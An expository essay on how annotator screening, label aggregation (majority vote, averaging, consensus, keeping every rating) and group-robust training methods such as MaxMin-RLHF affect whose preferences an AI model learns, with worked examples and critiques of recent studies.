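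Screening people at least spares those who dissent only occasionally. Suppose someone answers 50 questions that each divide people 70/30, and their answers are unrelated to one another. They will oppose the majority about 15 times, and almost never more than 30. A person who opposes the majority on most questions, perhaps because of their religion or where they grew up, is much more likely to be removed. Removing them also discards the answers on which they agreed with everyone else, and anything only they knew, such as how their community conducts funerals.

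### How three methods score a person

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common methods for finding spammers, using questions on which people can reasonably disagree. Each method scores every annotator, and the researchers removed those with the lowest scores.

The simplest score is a person's average agreement with every other annotator, measured by Cohen's κ.

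CrowdTruth multiplies two kinds of agreement:

quality score = agreement with other individuals × agreement with everyone else's combined answers

CrowdTruth gives less weight to questions that divide people, which protects dissenters somewhat. But it also gives less weight to agreement with people who have low scores. If the question about lending to a brother were the only one, someone who chose A would agree with 69 of the 99 other annotators and start with a quality score of about 0.64. Someone who chose B would agree with 29 and start at about 0.11. When CrowdTruth recalculates the scores, it gives little weight to agreement with the other 29 people who chose B, so after one round a B-chooser's agreement with other individuals falls from 0.29 to about 0.07.

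MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) assumes that every question has one correct answer, which it estimates from everybody's answers. On each question, an annotator either gives the correct answer, with probability θ, or spams by drawing from a personal mix of answers. On yes-or-no questions, the value of θ that best fits a person's answers is

θ = 1 − (error rate when the answer is yes) − (error rate when the answer is no)

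Someone who clicks at random is wrong half the time on both kinds of question, so their θ is 0. Someone who always answers no also gets 0, even if they agree with the majority 80% of the time because no is correct for 80% of the questions. A careful person who sides with the minority on 30% of both kinds of question gets 0.4. MACE can therefore rate a dissenter above a spammer, but it still treats each dissenting answer as spam.

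### What the methods removed

Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets, but only two still had both a record of known spammers and several people's answers to every question. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 had no record of spammers. One of the two, DICES-350, contains 123 people's safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations on a three-point scale. Its creators had identified 19 of the raters as spammers. The other is a survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In that survey, 207 people answered 16 questions about their work on a seven-point scale, and 40 of them were spammers.

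Keeping every annotator classifies 85% of them correctly in DICES-350 and 81% in the survey, because most are not spammers. Each removal raises that figure if the person was a spammer and lowers it otherwise. In the survey, no method beat keeping everyone at any cutoff, so spammers never made up more than half of the people a method removed. In DICES-350, κ and MACE did better than keeping everyone as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and they did best at about 2–4%, or two to five people. CrowdTruth soon did worse than keeping everyone.

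This test is strict, since a method would fail it even if 40% of the people it removed were spammers, twice the rate in the survey as a whole. The effect on the remaining answers is more informative. All three methods generally reduced the variety of answers to each question, CrowdTruth most of all. Less variety could be an improvement, since random clicks also add variety, so Fleisig and colleagues also compared the average remaining answer to each question with the average among genuine annotators. In the survey, the gap between these averages changed little while the methods removed fewer than 5% of people, and then it grew. On DICES-350, it grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other methods.

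They conclude that it is best to remove fewer than 5% of annotators by these methods. In the survey that is about ten people, so at least 30 of the 40 spammers would stay. The evidence comes from only two datasets, neither of which contains preference pairs, and the original researchers may have wrongly labeled some people as spammers. But it suggests that removing most spammers based on their answers alone would also distort the opinions in the data.

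### Why most spammers go unnoticed

Most spammers' answers varied about as much as good annotators' answers, and MACE and CrowdTruth gave the two groups similar scores. The few spammers who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, so their answers were less random than those of good annotators.

Fleisig and colleagues then simulated spammers who answered at random and spammers who always gave the dataset's most common answer. All three methods were good at finding the random spammers but much worse at finding the others, who often agree with other annotators. MACE found all of the spammers who gave the most common answer in DICES-350 but failed in the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so it estimated that a person who always gave that answer was nearly always correct. Testing a method on random spam can therefore make it look better than it is, much as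 testing Adaptive-DPO on random flips showed little about how it treats minority taste.

*Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) found both kinds of spammer among the most prolific annotators of its Reddit dataset, and removed anyone who agreed with the majority of the other annotators less than 25% of the time. If annotators chose among three labels (for Brexit, against it or neither), random clicks would match the majority about a third of the time, so a random clicker could easily pass. Someone who always chose "neither", the most common label, would pass even more easily. The low threshold does protect honest dissenters. The majority is a better guide on this task than on a matter of opinion, because annotators were judging what a post's author thought.

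### Ratings that may not be preferences

Researchers also can't assume that every rating records an opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers should check whether ratings do so before deciding how to combine them. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave essentially random answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer only because someone had asked. Other people have relevant values but form a judgment on the spot, so the wording or order of the questions can change it.

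In the 44 cases from PRISM, a person's ratings of the same answer differed by 35 points on average, and by up to 90, on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54.

Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and that people had formed a preference on the spot in 14. They attributed four to confusion or inattention and one to a genuine but unsettled opinion. All 25 cases with no real preference involved greetings, similar pleasantries or factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, and none of them were among the 25. This is partly because the researchers counted a rating as no real preference when they could not imagine a plausible reason for it. Still,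 a minority would lose very little if unstable ratings of greetings were discarded.

There are also few cases. The search began with 136 pairs of ratings that differed by at least 15 points, but in more than half of these pairs the person was rating two different responses. Some of the remaining differences may also be reasonable, because people rated responses within whole conversations, and the same response can be more helpful in one conversation than in another.

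Their evidence on wording comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people in the United States rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. A person's ratings of the two requests in a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In one extreme case, a person rated one version of a request for dangerous instructions about a nuclear reactor 100 and the other 0. Unless that person saw a difference that the researchers missed, at least one of those ratings doesn't reflect that person's opinion.

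### The filter that flipped harm labels

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. For this they did not use repeated questions. They had three AI models sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected if their ratings were grouped at random

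They included a theme only if the annotator had rated at least five prompts in it. They then kept the annotators whose inconsistency was below the median. For each prompt, they repeatedly sampled five of these annotators and labelled the prompt according to whether most of the five rated it above or below 50.

This measure can count careful distinctions as inconsistency. Suppose someone rates half of all requests 10 and the other half 90, and rates two of the five privacy requests 10 and the other three 90. Their inconsistency is 1.2, which the paper interprets as no more stable than random grouping. But they might give the same ratings next week, because they consider some questions about personal data harmless and others dangerous. Someone who rates every privacy request 90 would look perfectly consistent.

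The filter also removed mostly permissive people, since the more consistent half of annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the labels. It could equally mean that permissive people judge requests case by case while strict people object to whole themes, in which case the filter removes an opinion. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half of the 13.2 points, because that figure is the difference between the two halves. The paper describes it as the effect of filtering.

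The 18.6% is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which lists 17 flipped prompts when only the consistent half votes and 11 when only the inconsistent half does. If the analysis covered all 150 prompts in PluriHarms, 17 would be 11%, and the two counts together would be about 19%. Because many votes are close, removing any half of the annotators would probably flip some prompts.

The filter probably would not remove one demographic group much more than another, because race, sex, age, education and politics explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. But *PluriHarms* found that predictions tailored to individuals were more accurate than predictions of the consensus, which suggests that much of the disagreement reflects real differences between people. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their filter improves a reward model.

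### Testing people against themselves

A more direct test is to ask people the same question twice. If the 30 people who chose B on the lending question meant it, nearly all of them would choose B again, whereas only about half would if they had clicked at random.

The table shows how four imaginary annotators would do on questions with two answers. The careful dissenter agrees with the majority on 30% of them.

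| Test | Careful, usually agrees | Careful, usually disagrees | Clicks at random | Always clicks the left answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Attention checks passed | Nearly all | Nearly all | 50% | 50% |
| Same choice when the answers swap sides | Most | Most | 50% | None |

Agreement with the majority ranks the careful dissenter below both spammers. The other tests treat the two careful people alike.

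Attention checks and repeated questions measure different things, however. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were. When the responses were identical, they correctly gave the maximum rating 46 times out of 48. But when they rated ordinary pairs again after a delay, they gave exactly the same overall similarity rating only 16 times out of 24. Most of the changes were small, so these people were probably paying attention but found the pairs hard to rate precisely.

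Screening annotators with repeated questions can also remove careful people who have weak preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. Suppose a project repeats 20 questions and removes anyone who makes the same choice both times on ten or fewer. This rule would catch about 59% of random clickers, but it would also remove about 7% of people who repeat their choices 68% of the time, as those in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did. If 15% of annotators were random clickers, about four in ten of the people removed would be genuine annotators. The rule is imperfect, but it would not remove them for having unpopular opinions.

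Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items to check whether annotators are consistent adds only 5% to the cost of annotation. They warn that consistency does not prove a rating is valid, because an annotator can misunderstand the instructions in the same way every time.

### How recent projects screen annotators

The Community Alignment dataset's creators used attention tests and written reasons to check annotators. They removed more than 350 people who failed several checks of quality or performance, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. During a training phase, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests in which only one response was relevant. For example, a prompt might ask for a school science essay, and the irrelevant responses would be a recipe, a joke and text about booking a cruise. The creators removed anyone who failed two or more of these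 tests.

Annotators also explained their choices in writing, and auditors rated a sample of the explanations as low, medium or high quality. In the main phase, annotators had to explain 28% of their choices. The project removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons, pasted in the same text or seemed to use AI to write their explanations. None of these checks compared a person's preferences with the majority's, so someone who chose B on the lending question could pass by explaining why.

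The checks could still favour some groups over others. Annotators judging answers in Hindi or Portuguese still had to write their reasons in English so that the project's managers could audit them. A thoughtful person with poor English might therefore seem careless. According to the paper, its data may not represent places where people don't speak English at all.

In *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026), Hirakawa, Wada and colleagues had annotators rate computer-generated pictures of people wearing clothes as natural, slightly unnatural or unnatural. The researchers excluded anyone who failed checks with obvious answers, gave the same rating more than 80% of the time, or disagreed with the majority in more than 60% of cases. These rules cut the number of ratings from 1,149,144 to 480,412. They then dropped whole questionnaires on which annotators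 agreed too little, which left 431,800 ratings.

Many of the people removed were probably careless, since they had answered an email for a chance to win a $20 voucher. The rule about identical ratings also targets the kind of spammer that Fleisig and colleagues found easiest to recognise. The majority rule is harder to justify. If each of the five checks had one acceptable rating out of three, someone clicking at random would fail at least one more than 99% of the time, so the majority rule would mainly affect people who had been attentive enough to pass. If the majority rated 70% of the pictures natural, a person with a sharper eye for flaws who rated every picture a step lower would be excluded, even if they ranked the pictures in the same order as everyone else.

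The average agreement score rose from 0.286 to 0.550 after all the filtering. As with HelpSteer2, the increase doesn't show how many of the excluded ratings were careless.

Smaller studies also exclude people for disagreeing. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) left out one of six annotators because that person's agreement with the others was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the other five. Most of the disagreements among those five were about whether to call a tie, so the excluded person may have had a different idea of when two answers are equally good. The study then used the five to measure the accuracy of AI judges.

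*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) also allowed exclusion for low agreement, but a separate team made the decision. When the researchers restored the one excluded person's 14 reviews, the main result changed from 72.4% to 72.3%. Hirakawa and colleagues could run the same check on a larger scale by restoring the people who failed only the majority rule and retraining their model.

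## Majority vote, consensus only or every rating: what the trained model learns

After screening annotators, developers still have to decide what to do when the remaining people rate the same answer differently. They can take a vote, average the ratings, keep only the answers on which everyone agreed, or train on every rating. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* by training language models on five versions of the same ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxic language about 53% more than a majority vote did. They conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but they did not measure whether the models had kept anyone's minority view.

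### How groups rated the same answers

The ratings came from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about 3.1 raters per answer. The prompts all concerned gender. A model without safety training wrote the answers, sometimes instructed to reply as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy, so the answers ranged from considerate to hostile. The researchers removed about a quarter of the people they recruited because they failed attention checks, rushed, or gave the same rating for every quality. None of these checks compared a person's ratings with the majority's.

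Raters differed on about 85% of answers, but this is less serious than it sounds, because "agree" and "strongly agree" count as different ratings on the five-point scale. Even if all raters thought an answer was toxic and were equally likely to choose either rating, a group of three would differ 75% of the time.

Some of the differences were between groups, and the table lists the statistically significant ones as odds ratios. The last column converts each ratio into a percentage, assuming the comparison group has a 50% chance of giving a rating at or above a given level.

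| Group and comparison | Quality rated | Odds ratio | Chance, if 50% in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black participants, compared with White | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
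| Black participants, compared with White | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
| Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

The 18% in the first row is a reduction in odds, although the paper describes it as men rating answers 18% less toxic. Germans and Americans did not differ detectably on any of the five qualities. People within each group also disagreed a lot about toxicity, with Krippendorff's α (a measure of agreement similar to Cohen's κ) at only 0.33 to 0.44. Gender and politics are therefore weak predictors of how someone would rate a particular answer.

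### Five versions of the same ratings

Ali and colleagues used DPO to train seven openly available models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings. They treated the better-rated answer in each pair as the preferred one. All seven models were "uncensored" versions, which rarely refuse a request.

Suppose three people rate how toxic an answer is, from 1 to 5, and choose 1, 4 and 5. The first version of the data keeps all three ratings. The second averages them to 3.33 and rounds to 3. The third takes a majority vote, but the ratings tie, so it picks one at random. The fourth uses only one person's rating, and the fifth drops the answer because the raters were not unanimous.

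The table shows how much each version changed toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the same models before training. The number of unanimous answers is estimated from the 85% disagreement rate. The last column is calculated for the lending question rather than measured in the experiment. It shows how often the labels would favour A across many similar prompts, assuming that 70% of people prefer A and three annotators rate each prompt.

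| Version | Ratings used | Change in toxicity | Labels favouring A in a 70/30 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 | 70% |
| Rounded average | 1,761 | −0.229 | 78% |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 | 78% |
| One rater | 1,761 | −0.146 | 70% |
| Full consensus | about 260 | −0.039 | 93% |

The two right-hand columns rank the versions differently. Using one rater per prompt preserves the 70/30 split on average, because 30% of those raters prefer B, but it was among the weaker versions at reducing toxicity. Rounding the average exaggerates the majority as much as a vote does when there are only two options, but it reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating did. Only full consensus does badly in both columns. In the lending example, it would keep 37% of the prompts, and A would be preferred on 93% of those.

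Keeping only the examples that raters agree on can also change the mix of examples. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied 9,553 bullying comments from Instagram that five people had each graded as mild, moderate or severe. All five chose the same grade for only 392 comments. Keeping just those would raise the share of severe comments from 5% to 20%, presumably because people agree more easily about extreme cases. Like HelpSteer2, *RA-DPO* (2026), a method for detecting sexism, uses agreement to select preference pairs for training.

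### More data, or less noise?

The five versions differed in size. Compared with a majority vote, keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many ratings, and consensus gave them about a twentieth as many. Ali and colleagues mention that consensus leaves fewer examples, but they don't report how many preference pairs each version produced. A model trained on more pairs usually gets more updates and moves further from where it started. The poor result for consensus could therefore be largely due to the small amount of data. Training on every rating of 260 randomly chosen answers would help to separate the effect of having little data from the effect of requiring consensus.

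Dataset size cannot easily explain why averaging worked so well, because the averaged version also had one rating per answer. A more likely reason is that a majority vote wastes information when about three people choose among five options. If two raters disagree, or three all choose different ratings, the vote is tied and the "majority" is one person's rating picked at random. This would explain why majority vote did hardly better than a single rater.

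Averaging everyone's ratings partly cancels random errors. If each person's rating varies randomly around the same underlying value, averaging three ratings cuts the variance of the error to a third. DPO can get a similar benefit by training on each rating separately. On this explanation, keeping every rating helps because it reduces noise, whereas Ali and colleagues argue that the disagreement should be treated "as information rather than noise".

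Both could be partly true. Averaging gives a dissenter some influence, since ratings of 1, 1 and 5 become a 2, while a majority vote makes them a 1. But averaging also hides disagreement, because ratings of 1 and 5 become a 3, just like two neutral ratings. The model trained on the averages didn't learn which answers divided people, yet it still achieved 95% of the toxicity reduction.

### Whose idea of toxicity?

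OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini model judged the toxicity of the trained models' answers. Two human experts checked its judgments on 50 answers, and the average agreement rate was 0.85. This is reasonable evidence that the scores track obvious rudeness and threats. But like the automated scores used to test Adaptive-DPO, they don't measure whether a model came closer to the views of women, men or any other group.

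Training only on emotional-awareness ratings also lowered the toxicity score by about 0.146, the same amount as training on one rater's toxicity ratings. Almost any training that favours considerate answers over hostile ones seems to lower the score when the models start out uncensored. A larger reduction is therefore weak evidence that a model learned more about what different people find toxic.

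Making a model less toxic can go against a minority's view. Suppose two of three people consider a crude joke toxic and the third finds it harmless. A model that stops telling such jokes will score better on toxicity by following the majority's view. If only one of the three found the joke toxic, the same change would favour the minority. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered some items unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. Its method could only find reasons to rate an item as more unsafe, so it would not have detected groups that were more permissive than the majority.

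People can also see good and bad qualities in the same answer. In Ali and colleagues' data, raters also marked 21% of emotionally aware answers as toxic. Training a model to avoid toxic answers could therefore remove some that people valued for their emotional awareness.

### Models trained on one group's ratings

In a separate experiment, Ali and colleagues trained each model on ratings from a single group, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than those trained on men's. Emotional-awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. The judge marked each answer as either emotionally aware or not, so a difference of 0.046 means about 5 more emotionally aware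 answers in 100.

All three differences were statistically significant, but they were small compared with the difference of 0.084 between keeping every toxicity rating and taking a majority vote. They also appeared only in the quality being rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings did not detectably change emotional awareness.

GPT-4o-mini judged these models too, so a higher emotional-awareness score means that a model came closer to GPT-4o-mini's idea of emotional awareness, not that the group whose ratings trained it gave better feedback. Black participants may value different things in an answer and might prefer the model trained on their own ratings. Having each group rate both models would test this. The experiment shows that who supplies the ratings can change a model's behaviour, even with only a few hundred ratings per group (the 138 Black participants gave at most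 690 ratings of emotional awareness).

Leniency alone may not explain the differences either. If one group rated every answer a point higher than another group did, the order of the answers would be the same, and so would any preference pairs based on it. The models probably differ because the groups ranked some answers differently, although ties at the top of the scale could also contribute.

### Does keeping every label help the minority?

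Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) tested this more directly with classifiers in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*. They used HateXplain, a dataset in which three people labelled each of about 20,000 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained one classifier on the majority labels and another on the proportions of people who chose each label. A third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to make a prediction.

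On posts where people disagreed, the first classifier matched a minority annotator's label 29.1% of the time, the second 30.8% and the third 30.7%, so keeping the disagreement barely helped.

A classifier that learns the proportions perfectly still ranks the majority's label first, just as a reward model that fits a 70/30 split does. The minority's view appears only in the probabilities. When the classifiers confused hate speech and offensive language, their average confidence was 71% after training on majority labels, 65% after training on proportions, and 50% with separate outputs.

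Annotators in HateXplain also seem to have disagreed because they drew the line between hateful and offensive in different places, not because they were simply careless. They had highlighted the words that justified their labels, and when two people disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, their highlights overlapped about as much as when two people agreed. With three people per post and no information about their backgrounds, Muhumuza and colleagues couldn't tell whether the differences were cultural or personal.

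Bisharat and colleagues found a clearer benefit when they compared whole distributions of labels instead of the most likely label. On a dataset of irony judgments, a model that predicted the distribution matched both men's and women's judgments better than one trained on majority labels. But the gap in how well it matched the two groups stayed the same, because the model predicts one distribution for each comment, regardless of who is reading it. Narrowing that gap would require a further change, such as giving one group's judgments extra weight in training.

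Models that predict each person separately don't fully solve the problem. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that such models predict people better when those people tend to agree with others. Having more ratings from a person made no detectable difference to how well the models predicted them. So people with unpopular opinions may get worse predictions even when a dataset keeps every label and records who gave it.

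### When most people accept more than one answer

A vote can also discard answers that most people like. In June 2026, *Hidden Consensus* reported a study in which 20 people in Malaysia judged answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as language, religion and work. Three AI models each answered every prompt, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not. Each person could accept any number of the three answers, including none.

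One prompt was about using Malay in a private company. All three raters accepted an answer with practical advice about corporate life, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and the language of business. If developers keep only the answer with the most support, they discard the second answer.

On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers each had the support of two or more raters, so picking a single winner discarded at least one majority-supported answer. The third answer, C, lost the largest share of its acceptances. It received 193, but only 39 of them were on the 14 prompts it won, so the other 80% had no effect on the result. B lost 55% of its acceptances and A lost 30%.

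C's loss depends partly on how the researchers broke ties, since 44 prompts had no unique winner, but the 79% does not. B received more acceptances than A (220 against 212) but won only 36 prompts to A's 57. Giving ties to the earlier letter would produce a pattern like this and would disadvantage C most.

These losses are different from the loss of a minority preference. In the lending example, suppose 35 of the 70 people who chose A would also be happy with B. Then deleting the 30 choices of B would remove an answer that 65 of the 100 people would be happy with, even though only a minority prefer it to A.

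We can also use the study's figures to estimate how often someone was left with an answer they rejected. Raters accepted the winning answer in 286 of 321 cases and rejected it in 35. In six of those 35 cases, the rater rejected all three answers. In the other 29, or 9% of the 321, they accepted another answer. So picking one winner reduced the range of acceptable answers on most prompts, but it seldom left a rater with only an answer they found unacceptable.

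The 79% doesn't prove that raters shared particular reasons for accepting the discarded answers. They marked 65% of answers as acceptable (625 of 963). If each rater had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported answers. *Hidden Consensus* argues that raters were not accepting answers indiscriminately, because those who accepted more answers agreed with the majority about as often as the others did. But a rater who accepted everything would also agree with the majority about 88% of the time, since only one of the other two raters would have to accept an answer to form a majority. The written reasons are better evidence, and the paper gives examples in which raters clearly explained what they valued in a discarded answer.

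Some answers may also have been too similar for the choice to matter much. The researchers asked the three models to agree, disagree and take a balanced position, but the answers to sensitive prompts were sometimes all cautious. This is a common problem with preference data. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 language models. If none of the answers expresses a value, keeping every rating can't preserve it.

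The sample of 20 people was small and was not meant to represent Malaysia. Fifteen were women, nine were Chinese and five were Malay. The researchers assigned prompts at random, so people may have judged questions about regions or communities other than their own. With only three raters per prompt, one person's decision could determine whether an answer had majority support.

The researchers did not train a model, so the study doesn't show how much variety training would remove. Researchers could measure the effect by training one model on the winners and another on all the majority-supported answers, then sampling many answers from each.

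## Giving more weight to the group the model serves worst

Training on every rating gives each person equal influence, so on the lending question the 70 people who prefer A still outweigh the 30 who prefer B. Some methods give extra weight to the group the model serves worst, treating a high loss as a sign that the group's preferences have been neglected.

### Training for the worst case

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* describes how a small difference between groups can grow. People whom a speech recogniser often misunderstands may stop using it. The next version trains on less of their data, serves them worse and loses more of them. In one example, two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy, but after 500 rounds of ordinary training one group had nearly vanished from the data.

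The paper's remedy doesn't require anyone to know who belongs to which group. It considers every way of reweighting the data within a certain distance of the original, and trains the model to do well on the worst of them. To guarantee protection for a group with share α of the population, the distance has to be

radius = (1/α − 1)²

This is 5.4 for a 30% group and 9,801 for a 1% group. At 9,801, the worst case can put all the weight on about one example in 10,000, and those examples could easily be mistakes.

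In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) limited the worst case to known groups by using a group label for every training example. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the largest of the groups' average losses. At first it made no difference on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that they sorted by hair colour. The network had memorised the training data, so every group's loss was close to zero and no group stood out as the worst.

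The method worked once a strong penalty on large parameters kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly. Accuracy on blond men, the smallest group, was then much higher. Worst-group accuracy rose from 41.1% with ordinary training to 86.7%, while average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.5%.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, again dropped the group labels from the training data. They trained a first model briefly, collected the examples it got wrong, and trained a second model on data that repeated each of those examples many times. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO, and lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.3%.

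On Waterbirds, the worst group made up only 19% of the error set, though that was 16 times its share of the training data. The method still needs some group labels to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 62.5%. Group labels on 119 photographs were enough to avoid this.

### How MaxMin-RLHF finds groups and trains for them

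Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to preference training in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They prove that a model trained on one pooled reward must fall short of what would be best for a group, and that the shortfall is larger if the group is small or its preferences are distinctive. They call this an impossibility result, but no single model, including theirs, can be best for two groups that want different things, so their method offers a different compromise.

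The method first sorts annotators into groups using expectation-maximisation. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The method assigns each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest combined probability to all of that person's choices. It then refits each reward model on the choices of its own annotators, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

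Suppose one reward model gives each of a person's five choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.3. The five choices together are about 69 times as likely under the first model, since (0.7/0.3)^5 ≈ 69. With a single choice the ratio would be only 2.3, so the method needs several choices from each person and a record of who made them.

The language model then trains on this objective:

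maximise, over π, the lowest group's average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model)

At each step, the method checks which group's reward model gives the current answers the lowest average score, and updates the language model to raise that score.

Finding the group with the lowest score assumes that scores are comparable across groups. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on gaps between scores, so adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model wouldn't change how well it fits that group's choices. But it would make the group look better off and could shift all the training effort to another group. Developers therefore need a common scale, which the choices alone don't provide.

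### A compromise answer to the lending question

Suppose a third answer, C, advises lending a small sum with a written repayment plan. The table shows how much each answer is worth to each group.

| Answer | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | Weighted average | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.6 |

Maximising the average selects A, and maximising the lowest group's value selects C. Moving from A to C lowers the value for each person in the majority by 0.3 and raises it for each person in the minority by 0.6. If the majority were smaller than two-thirds, maximising the average would also select C.

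A model can also vary its answers. Without the KL penalty, the best max-min policy gives C 91% of the time and B 9% of the time, which is worth 0.64 to each group. This result doesn't depend on the groups' sizes.

Without C, the best the rule can do is give A half the time and B half the time. The average value then falls from 0.70 to 0.50. Max-min is therefore much more attractive when a good compromise exists. The raters in *Hidden Consensus* often accepted several answers to the same prompt, so such compromises may be fairly common.

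### Results for simulated majorities and minorities

In the first experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, GPT-2 wrote film reviews. The majority group, which accounted for 80% of the preference data, wanted positive reviews, and the minority wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because one review can satisfy both groups completely.

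The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an openly available model, and three pairs of groups with different preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators. The table gives results for the first pair, in percent. Reward accuracy is how often the single reward model predicted a group's choices. Win rate is how often the trained model's answers beat those of the original Tulu2-7B, judged by each group's preferences.

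| Training (majority to minority) | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 57.8 | 44.0 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 54.8 | 48.0 |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 55.1 | 45.1 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5 | 60.0 |

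Even when the majority was only twice as large as the minority, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than chance. Across all three pairs, the minority's average win rate was 57.2% with MaxMin-RLHF and 45.4% with a single reward when the majority was ten times as large. The majority's average was also slightly higher with MaxMin-RLHF, at 56.6% compared with 55.0%.

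These figures probably overstate the method's benefit. The researchers tested the sorting step on groups of equal size, so the fairer comparison is with a single reward at 1:1, where the second group's average win rate was 52.9%. The remaining gain is about four points, which is small because each win rate, measured on 50 prompts, has a standard error of around seven points. The procedure sorted every simulated user correctly by the fourth round, but real people don't fall into such clearly separate groups.

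*MPO* (2025) also raises two practical objections to MaxMin-RLHF. Training is unstable because it has to balance competing goals, and it takes a lot of computation because several reward models must be fitted before reinforcement learning. *MPO* instead combines models that have already been trained for different preferences.

### Group-robust preference optimisation

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply group DRO directly to the DPO loss, so they need no separate reward models. (They shorten the name to GRPO, but it has nothing to do with the reinforcement learning method of that name.) The method assumes that developers know each annotator's group, and its objective is

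minimise, over π, the largest of the groups' average DPO losses

Training gives each group a weight, which grows faster when the group's loss is higher. The prompt also identifies the group, so the model can learn to answer each group differently, which reduces the need to compromise between them.

They tested a version of the method on Gemma-2B, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with the same training without group weights, it improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. The weight shifted toward the second and fifth groups, which were Egypt and Japan if the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries. Japan had the most data of the five, so the group a model serves worst isn't always the smallest.

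### Small groups, divided groups and missing labels

A very small group can decide the outcome under a max-min rule. If the majority in the lending example were 99% of people, the rule would still choose C over A. Among 100 people, 99 would lose 0.3 each so that one could gain 0.6. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative, and suggest mixing it with the average.

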